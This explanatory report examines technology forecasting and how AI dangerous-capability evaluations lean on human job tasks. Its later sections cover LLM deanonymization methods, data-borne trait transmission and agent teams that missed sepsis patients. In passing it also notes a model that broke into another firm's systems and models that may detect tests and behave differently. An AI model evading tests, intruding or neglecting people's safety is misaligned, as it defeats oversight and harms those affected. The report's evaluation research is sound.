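A bigger limitation is that Ward's team measured originality, while a forecaster needs accuracy. An alien with eyes is unoriginal but may be a good guess, since eyes evolved many times on Earth. The experiments help explain why a forecaster's first idea resembles something familiar, but they can't show that a stranger idea would have been more accurate.

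### Rewards for copying people

Brynjolfsson mainly argues that people put too much effort into building machines that match human intelligence, compared with machines that help people do new things. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine could answer questions so much like a person that nobody could tell the difference. Brynjolfsson thinks matching human intelligence has been the goal of thousands of researchers and companies ever since.

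He blames the incentives of three groups. Managers like projects with a measurable saving. Researchers need problems that are new, useful and solvable, and they know a task is possible if people can already do it. Governments often tax work more heavily than machines. In the United States in 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

To show what copying people would miss, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks. The machines would herd sheep, make clay pots, weave tunics, repair carts, and burn incense and chant for the sick. The Greeks would have endless leisure, but they would be far less healthy and prosperous than people are today, because free pots and tunics have limited value. He concludes that most of the value created since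 then came from goods that not even ancient kings could have.

His comparison spans 3,500 years, so it exaggerates how much of that value came from new capabilities. Over that much time, many small improvements to old tasks can add up to something that would look entirely new to an ancient Greek. No ancient king could cross a continent by rail, for example, but much of the railway's value came from cheaper freight.

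Brynjolfsson's thought experiment also leaves out the job of inventing. If the machines could do all Greek work, they could do Daedalus's work too, and might then invent medicines and engines. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines began with a job of this kind. Brynjolfsson's example is therefore a better argument against copying a fixed list of tasks than against copying the ability to invent. He also gives a reason to expect that too much effort goes into copying people, but doesn't measure that effort or show how much would be too much.

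The same incentives can make forecasts of substitution more likely to come true, because if investors mostly pay for machines that replace workers, companies will try to build them. *Failed technology futures* (2000) argues more generally that expectations help shape how a technology develops. Forecasters may also have interests of their own. In *Technological change and social forecasting*, Salomon found that forecasts of telecommuting (working from home by computer or telephone) typically overestimated how many people would do it. He attributed this partly to the appeal of the idea and partly to the interests of various groups.

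Incentives may also help explain why Western Union, which sold telegrams, turned down the telephone while newspapers were predicting that it would bring opera into the home. But the journalists still imagined a familiar kind of entertainment, as we would expect from Ward's results.

### Horses, letters and road traffic

Forecasters who treat a new technology as a substitute can also misjudge what will happen to the old one. Two goods are complements if more use of one increases demand for the other, as with cars and petrol. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of communications, argues in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that people often mistake complements for substitutes.

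One of his examples is the horse. Both supporters and opponents of railways expected trains to make horses unnecessary, but the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. Trains carried goods cheaply between stations, but horses carried goods to the station, and there was more to carry as the economy grew. Railway companies also used horses to move wagons around their yards. Cars and lorries eventually replaced most working horses, so both sides correctly predicted that horses would be replaced, but not when or by which machine.

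Odlyzko similarly argues that communication and travel have grown together, although people have expected for about two centuries that better communication would reduce travel. For example, someone who works from home may drive less to the office but more to see clients and family.

Forecasters also expected newer ways of sending messages to reduce the use of older ones. In *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, Odlyzko (2000) collected American figures showing how slowly this happened. The table gives average use per person.

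| Year | Pieces of mail a year | Telegrams a year | Telephone calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 94 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1930 | 227 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1950 | 299 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1970 | 418 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1998 | 733 | No figure | 6.3 |

Mail kept growing throughout this period, despite repeated predictions that the telegraph, the telephone and e-mail would reduce it. By the end, about half of it was advertising, and households sent only about a tenth of first-class letters. Telephone calls may well have replaced many personal letters, while advertising more than made up for the loss. The telegram did lose out to newer services, but not until seventy years after Bell's telephone patent. American mail volume also began to fall after 2006 and was down by almost half by 2024. The forecasters who expected electronic messages to replace letters were partly right, but many were decades early.

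The evidence on travel is more mixed than Odlyzko's summary suggests. *An Input-Output Analysis of the Relationships Between Communications and Travel for Industry* reports that short-term studies of single uses, such as telecommuting, tend to find that communication replaces trips. A broader study of 44 European industries in 1980 found strong evidence that the two were complements, but household spending in Australia and Britain between 1960 and 1986 suggests they were substitutes. Communication and travel may also grow together simply because people become richer and buy more of both. Odlyzko's example of the railway and the horse is more convincing because he can explain exactly how railways created work for horses.

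Counting replacements also misses messages that replaced nothing. *Expansion of Relationships* points out that nobody would have considered sending many of these faxes and e-mails before. *From Substitution to Stimulation* says the fax began as a substitute for couriers and the post, then grew until it carried more than they ever could. It adds that ten million people watching a football match on television haven't saved ten million trips to the stadium.

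The old tool can also improve in response to competition. Rosenberg notes that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and that new machinery cut the sailing ships' crews by at least two-thirds. A forecaster who compares a new tool with the current version of the old one will tend to expect replacement too soon.

### A defence of forecasting substitutes

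Substitutes are easier to forecast. If people already pay for a task, the main questions are whether a machine can do it and at what cost. For a new capability, a forecaster also has to guess whether anyone will want it. Suppose a substitute and a new capability each have a 50 percent chance of working. If people are certain to want the substitute, a forecast that they will adopt it has a 50 percent chance of being right. If there is only a 30 percent chance that people will want the new capability once it works, the same forecast for it has a 15 percent chance of being right.

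The 30 percent is not unreasonably low. Mokyr reports that 70 percent of new products that reach supermarket shelves are gone within a year, and most of those do something familiar. Many past predictions of new capabilities were also wrong, such as human hibernation on the 1967 list. Using forecasts from the 1960s, Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that rapid progress in electronics misled people into exaggerating change in other fields.

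This is a good defence of describing a machine as a substitute when a forecaster has to make a single prediction, but it overstates how safe such predictions are. Businesses had long paid for dictation, yet the office phonograph sold badly. The supersonic airliner Concorde did an old task much faster, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. The scored lists of forecasts don't show how large the advantage of predicting substitutes is.

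The defence is also weaker when a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose investigating a possible new capability costs $10,000 and overlooking a real one would cost $10 million. Investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance that the capability is real exceeds one in a thousand, even though nearly all investigations at odds close to that will find nothing. A government trying to prevent a disaster can't reasonably ignore such long odds, although an investor choosing one product to build can.

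## How dangerous-capability evaluations use human job tasks

Missing a dangerous new capability can lead to serious harm, so designers of dangerous-capability evaluations have good reason to look beyond substitutes for human work. AI companies mostly do so when they define the dangers, which they describe by the harm a model could cause or help someone cause. But the tests for those dangers often use tasks from human jobs.

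### From threat to decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies. The first element they share is a set of capability thresholds, levels at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached one, a developer works through roughly these steps:

1. Describe a path from the model to serious harm, including who would act and what stops them now. This is the threat model.
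2. Turn the difficult steps on that path into tasks that a model can attempt safely.
3. Find out how well people do on the same tasks, or what they can do without the model. This is the human baseline.
4. Decide which results would mean that the model has reached the threshold, or is close to it.
5. Run the tests, and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets each critical level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm along one of these paths. It also sets a lower alert threshold, so that a model doesn't reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments. If a model reaches the critical level, the company requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable,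 before it releases the model. Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for other kinds of severe risk, but it can't set a level or design a test for a capability on a path that nobody foresaw.

Many smaller choices also affect the result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, its computing budget and the choice of grader. A model may fail a task only because the tester gave it poor tools, so Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kind of tools that people would later build around them.

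OpenAI's decisions about its model Astra are an example of the last step. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The company therefore had to apply stronger safeguards.

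The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic at first promised to pause development if it couldn't have the required safeguards ready in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

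### Replacing researchers or doubling the pace

Human jobs are most prominent in the thresholds for AI research and development. Companies worry about a model's ability to do this work because a model that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (current version April 2025) each define the danger in two ways.

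| Developer | Human role | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Double the earlier rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI progress well above historical rates, because people have used the model to speed it up |
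| OpenAI | Act as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months |

Anthropic has moved furthest from a job-based threshold. Version 2 of its policy, from October 2024, had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The current policy no longer has that threshold. Its only job-based criterion is replacing the entire research staff, and a second criterion, a doubled pace of progress, can be met instead.

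According to Anthropic, readers of version 3.0 of its policy couldn't tell whether "doubling" meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. The current policy specifies progress and gives an example. If developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. A company progressing at double that rate would make two years' gains in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would be a much smaller change.

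On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. If its only criterion had been whether its models could replace every researcher, it might not have made the announcement yet.

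Measuring the pace of research also helps find new capabilities, because the measurement would show a speedup even if a model achieved it in a way that no researcher ever had.

But a threshold based on the pace of progress can be triggered late. Google DeepMind's version applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress, so testing a model before it is used cannot show that it has reached the threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's fivefold criterion would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before it took effect. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting expected as well as observed progress. It is also hard to tell whether a speed-up came from AI or from the company buying more computers.

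### Twelve thresholds sorted by yardstick

The next table sorts all twelve thresholds in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's current policies by what a model must do to meet them, counting Anthropic's two criteria for AI research separately. It omits OpenAI because the company was rewriting its framework in August after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

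| Yardstick | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift to people | Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Two levels of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with cyberattacks | 4 |
| Human role | Replacing a leading weapons specialist; replacing all research staff | Replacing any team of AI researchers | 3 |
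| Harmful outcome | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Large-scale manipulation; evading oversight | 3 |
| Pace of AI progress | Doubled | Well above historical rates | 2 |
| Property of the model alone | None | None | 0 |

Only three of the twelve thresholds compare the model with a human role. One of these, Anthropic's specialist threshold, is debatable because it also involves a team of people using the model. If it counts as uplift, only two thresholds are job-based. The evading-oversight level could count as a property of the model, since it also depends on how well the model understands its own situation.

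The specialist threshold shows why a company might deliberately use a human role to define a dangerous capability. Anthropic thinks a shortage of experts is now the main barrier to developing new weapons as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. A model would meet the threshold if a team with millions of dollars could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred "world-leading specialists". If that shortage prevents the harm, it makes sense to check whether a model can replace a specialist. This reasoning fails if a model finds a route to such weapons that no specialist would have taken.

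No current threshold in the table depends only on the model, but OpenAI has suggested a measure that could. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model had reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better predictions. It needs no human task or baseline, but it doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do.

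### Cyber and biology tests

Even when a company defines a danger by its outcome, test designers often take the tests for it from human work. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, grades some of its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice to expert.

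Biology evaluations often compare a model's score with that of specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) gave virologists questions from their own areas of expertise, and they answered about 22 percent correctly. OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44 percent, a result that would be hard to interpret without the virologists' scores. But the test consists of laboratory questions that experts knew how to write and mark, so it can't show whether a model knows something about viruses that no virologist does.

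A test of known tasks can still give warning of a new capability. A model that solves very hard hacking puzzles is probably also better at attacks nobody has tried, because both require understanding software. How far this holds is an empirical question, and it matters most for abilities unlike anything on the test.

### METR's time horizon

Cybench's use of solving times resembles METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR introduced this measure in March 2025. It pays skilled people to attempt a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take, though for some tasks it has used estimates. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

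P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here P is the model's chance of success and t is the time a skilled person needs, in minutes. A more capable model has a higher a, and b measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic curve falls smoothly from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. Because of the logarithm, an increase from one hour to two affects the result as much as an increase from ten hours to twenty.

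The chance of success is one half when a − b × log₂ t is zero. The time horizon is therefore:

h = 2^(a ÷ b)

Suppose that the fit for some model gives a = 6 and b = 1. Its time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the curve gives these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | log₂ t | 6 − log₂ t | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 2 | 88% |
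| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10 | −4 | 2% |

The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model might finish a 64-minute task in three minutes. It can also fail at tasks within the horizon, and it has at least an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 25 minutes or less.

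METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because they come from different tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

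The critic of OpenAI's fivefold criterion would replace it with the time horizon, and have developers halt when that reaches two months. If two months means about 330 working hours, the threshold is 12 times the current figure. At a doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. This rule would be easier to apply than OpenAI's, provided that METR could still find people to do the tasks and be timed. Each attempt would take a person two months, whereas an attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days.

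The measure doesn't work for a task that no human has completed, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no human completion time to use. An evaluator who leaves such a task out will calculate the same horizon whether or not the model can do it. Treating the task as infinitely long doesn't work either, because the curve then puts the model's chance of success at zero, and a single success would contradict that.

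The evaluator could also guess a time, but the result then depends on the guess. If the guess is 100 hours, the model with a 64-minute horizon has about one chance in 700 of succeeding. If the guess is 10,000 hours, it has about one chance in 500,000, so the same success would look far more surprising.

For some tasks, an estimate of how long a person would need can be accurate but misleading. If a biologist needs a month to find the shape of one protein, finding the shapes of 200 million would take nearly 17 million years of work. The total is so large because there are many proteins, not because each one is that difficult. Counting ENIAC as 2,400 human computers is misleading in the same way.

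### Above the human level

Measuring a model against people also becomes less useful once the model is better than they are. Manheim uses chess as an example in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded computers' moves, and their grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. This would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because grandmasters didn't always choose the moves that won. People could still measure progress from the results of games between programs.

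Manheim points out that many fields have no such contest. If a model detects a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, the doctors will mark its answer wrong, and the improvement will lower its score. Checking which patients fell ill a year later could reveal the mistake, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. He argues that evaluators in such fields may not notice when a model has passed the best humans, because their methods are "usually anchored to humans".

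Tests designed for people can mislead even at lower levels of ability. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test. The dog would score nothing, partly because it can't read, although it clearly has some intelligence. A test that works for people may likewise fail to measure the same ability in an AI model. It can also overstate what a model can do. A person who passes a medical exam can usually hold a sensible conversation with a patient, but one can't assume this of a model with the same score.

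### How much a model helps people

Uplift studies compare what people can do with a model and without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three groups, consisting of people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

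Suppose beginners complete 10 percent of a task without the model and 50 percent with it, while the model alone completes 40 percent. The uplift is 50 ÷ 10 = 5. Vaccaro and colleagues also calculate synergy, which is the combined performance divided by that of the person or the model alone, whichever is better. Here the synergy is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, so most of the improvement came from the model.

The uplift ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous people become. If the success rate rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, the uplift is 5, but most attempts would still fail. Researchers therefore need to report the success rates as well as the ratio.

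If people score zero on a task without the model and above zero with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" and want it to receive the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is a beginner who gains an ability that trained people already have, so "novel" means new to that person. To show that a capability was new to everyone, researchers would have to think of the task and then show that leading experts also scored zero on it without the model.

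Researchers can't ethically have volunteers build weapons, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want proof that success on the harmless task predicts success on similar tasks. They also want studies large enough to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting an uplift that matters for safety, such as a fivefold one. They criticise earlier studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples and missing control groups.

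Researchers can also score a model directly on the steps of a harmful path. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance a person along a path towards misuse. The study measured twelve commercial models' knowledge of chemical and biological dangers, how well their refusals held up under pressure, and how usable their answers were when those refusals failed. Within each model family, this knowledge increased over time.

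This definition doesn't mention any human job, but it also has gaps, since Jin and colleagues exclude models that act independently over long periods. They also relied on human experts to check the AI model that did the grading. The grading model's scores were about 18 to 24 points higher than the experts' on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models.

### What public benchmarks cover

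AI companies also publish scores on benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether popular benchmarks cover the risks that the European Union's AI Act addresses. A code of practice for the Act lists thirteen capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as making things up.

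They worked in this order:

1. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used.
2. They chose five of those benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions.
3. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and tendencies that each one tested.
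4. They tried three AI models as labellers and chose the one that agreed best with the experts. Its agreement score, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.
5. That model then labelled every question.

The table gives their totals for the thirteen capabilities.

| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Handling images, sound and other kinds of data | 9,502 |
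| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools and computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

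These add up to 11,696, so at most 6 percent of the questions tested any listed capability. Even this figure is too high, because most of the 9,502 questions in the top row only describe something visual in words, such as a geometry diagram, and don't test whether a model can handle images. The benchmarks concentrated on tendencies. On average, 62 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, which often just meant that it might get a fact wrong.

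More than half of the questions behind these figures come from MMLU, a benchmark made largely from school and professional exams. The study counts 115,700 MMLU questions, which matches the size of the whole published dataset, including training questions. Only about 14,000 belong to the test itself. Including the extra questions distorts the totals but not the zeros, because a capability that is missing from the full dataset is also missing from the test.

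The other choice does affect the zero counts. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety. But programming is a large part of both AI research and hacking, so the study probably understates how much public tests cover those two abilities. It also excludes the private tests that companies run or commission. The companies' own frameworks at least partly cover the three capabilities that had no questions.

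The study is therefore good evidence that a high score on general benchmarks shows little about safety, but weak evidence that nobody tests for these dangers. Because it only compares the benchmarks with the European list, it also cannot identify capabilities missing from both.

### The replacement paradigm

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that AI researchers usually consider a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. They call this the "Replacement Paradigm". Since benchmarks steer research, they think this encourages developers to build systems that replace people and to pay less attention to abilities that matter when people and AI work together, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty.

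Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much people achieve with AI. As a first experiment, they suggest giving real software problems to people alone, to AI alone, and to people working with AI, either in real time or taking turns. Researchers would also take the AI away and test whether participants had become better programmers. They would still keep tests of AI alone, which they accept are necessary for applications such as self-driving cars.

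Their concern resembles Brynjolfsson's worry about building machines that imitate people, and has a similar weakness. They give reasons to think benchmarks push developers towards replacing workers, but they don't measure how strongly. Customers who want to save on wages might push developers the same way even if every benchmark measured teamwork.

Kulveit and colleagues regard dangerous-capability tests as a partial exception. They describe tests for misuse as "in essence, evaluations of a human-AI team", because the tests consider what a person could do with the model. They add that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

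This is true of the four uplift thresholds in the earlier table, but not of METR's time horizon or the thresholds for replacing researchers, which concern AI doing the work itself. Testing the AI alone makes sense when the danger is that a model will act without anyone's permission, because a test that included a helpful person wouldn't measure what the model can do on its own.

Defenders of current evaluations can reply that threat models start from harms rather than jobs, although this only helps with harms that somebody has imagined. The designer asks how a catastrophe could happen, and considers a human role only where a shortage of skilled people prevents it. At most three of the twelve thresholds depend on a role, which supports the reply. Designers also have to choose which tasks to test, because, as Burden notes, the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of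 ways they can vary. Ten ways with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, so it is sensible to start with the ones that could kill people.

Another reply is that human baselines make results interpretable. A score of 44 percent means little without knowing that specialists score 22 percent, and an official can understand "a task that takes an expert three days" without knowing what a logistic curve is. This is a strong argument for reporting human baselines, but it doesn't justify limiting tests to tasks that people can do.

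Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks without comparing it to people, because they can check whether it breaks into a test system, even if no person could. No one can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so for those weapons evaluators still have to rely on specialists' judgment and harmless substitute tasks.

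## AI capabilities that no human job contains

Evaluators test whether a model can break into a computer system because people already knew about break-ins. They are more likely to overlook abilities that nobody uses for a living, which may include recognising an author from a few paragraphs of their writing.

### Working out who wrote a text

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. By 2024, people who used OpenAI's GPT-4 base model for writing had noticed that it sometimes identified them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, tried it as a writing assistant and simulated a conversation about his work. The character in the conversation kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. A programmer fairly well known among users of the Haskell language entered two draft paragraphs of a blog post.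 After about two rounds, the model generated a link, containing her name, to the place where she kept her drafts.

Stories like these leave out the model's wrong guesses. janus, a pseudonymous researcher who works with base models, didn't know whether any record of the two incidents survived, but ran a small test that others could repeat. The test used two comments from an online discussion about testing AI models, one by gwern, a prolific essayist, and one by Beth Barnes of METR. janus added the words "comment by" after each comment and looked at the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. The model assigned about 92 percent to gwern for his comment and about 6 percent to Barnes for hers.

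Six percent is high for one name among everyone who writes online. But the subject was a large clue, because few people discuss the testing of language models in such detail. Two comments also can't show how often the model would succeed with an ordinary writer.

Forensic linguists already identify authors, usually by comparing a disputed text with samples from a few suspects. A regular reader of gwern might also have recognised his comment. But no person could recognise thousands of writers without a list of suspects, because nobody has read them all. That part of the AI's ability is new, though the evidence for it is so far mostly anecdotal.

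### Identifying anonymous accounts at scale

There is better evidence that models can identify people from the facts they mention. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer personal attributes from posts on online forums. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether a model could name the person behind an account.

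Researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles and so revealed their real names. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers had names, links and other direct identifiers removed from the summaries. They then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the others.

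Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details. The agent tried to identify 33 of them who had talked about their past research. It appeared to get nine right, got two wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so they couldn't be certain of the nine.

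For larger collections of accounts, they used a method with four steps:

1. A model extracts clues from each person's posts, such as interests, location and writing style.
2. A search program finds the most similar profiles among thousands of candidates.
3. A model compares the best candidates and chooses one.
4. The model rates its confidence, so that the researchers can discard doubtful matches.

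Set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, the language-model method linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An older method without language models linked 0.1 percent. The new method matched only 2.8 percent of users across film discussions on Reddit, probably because people reveal less about themselves when they discuss films.

All these results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and the edited summaries still included facts such as employers. Because of those facts, the Hacker News test also doesn't confirm the stories in which GPT-4 seemed to recognise people from their prose.

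Lermen and colleagues' agent relies on clues that a good investigator would notice, and does in minutes what could take a person hours. They don't claim that it necessarily exceeds human skill. By the definition used for railways and telephone cables, this is an old task done more cheaply. If an investigator needed three hours per account and cost $50 an hour, investigating a million accounts would cost $150 million, which a rich government could have paid. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per account, so the same search would cost at most $4 million.

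The lower price matters more to people who could never have hired an investigator. A stalker needs only one correct match and can now try for a few dollars. Although the ability is mostly not new, it could severely harm individuals, and a government could use it against thousands of anonymous critics.

None of the twelve thresholds in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies mentions identifying a text's author, and neither does the European list of thirteen capabilities. Developers have paid some attention to it, since Nicholas Carlini, who works at Anthropic, co-authored Lermen's study. But users had noticed the ability in GPT-4 about two years before the study appeared.

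*Truesight* proposes a benchmark of how well models can identify authors, partly because a model that can tell who wrote a prompt may also be able to tell that the prompt is part of a test, and behave differently. It also warns that training a model to be an assistant may stop it from revealing what it can infer. An evaluator who asks the assistant to name an author might get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the model can't identify the author.

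### Passing on a trait through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a preference to another through data that had no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves, it worked like this:

1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
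2. They threw away any answer that contained anything except numbers.
3. They trained another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about wolves.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in fifty different ways, a hundred times each.

Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. Afterwards it did so in up to 50 percent.

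No human job involves anything like this. A spy can hide a message in a list of numbers, but the spy has to put it there deliberately and the recipient has to know the code. Nobody told the teacher model to send a message, and a person who read its numbers would find nothing about wolves. Calling this a capability is odd, though, because it is a side effect of training rather than a task the model performs on request.

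The effect is also fragile. Every conversation in the training data opened with the same short text, which gave the model's name and described it as a helpful assistant. When Nief and colleagues left this text out of the test, the student mentioned wolves only about 13 percent of the time. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which takes less computing power because it trains only a small addition to the model. They conclude that subliminal learning is a product of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on a trait.

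Their title is slightly broader than what they could test, because Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for customers. A fragile effect can also be strong in the right conditions. One student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when the opening text in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT, but in less than 1 percent when the opening text gave its usual name, Qwen. An evaluator who used the wrong opening would have found no sign of the preference.

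Researchers discovered this effect while studying how training changes models, not through a dangerous-capability evaluation. Companies often train models on text written by other models, so a harmful tendency might spread through data that looks clean, and an attacker might try to spread one deliberately. The effect is fragile, which makes both less likely. The company thresholds don't cover it because they describe what a model can do or help people do, not how its output might change another model.

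### Teams of agents

A list of human jobs also contains little information about what happens when many workers form an organisation. In 2026, Shen and colleagues found that teams of AI agents could achieve more than a single agent but pay less attention to safety. Later that year, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases but spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be:

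(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between patients and money. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about thirty times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and about five for Opus 4.1, both older models. But in another experiment, in which the agents had to keep false stories out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview's teams scored only three points below the single agent, the smallest gap of any model. An evaluator could not have predicted either result by testing one agent, or the sepsis result by testing a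 team on news.

The researchers had an AI model read the agents' records for signs that responsibility had been lost between them. Team members were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they were also less likely to fix it, often because the problem lay outside their own part. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on sepsis, but 4 points higher after the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news experiment, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

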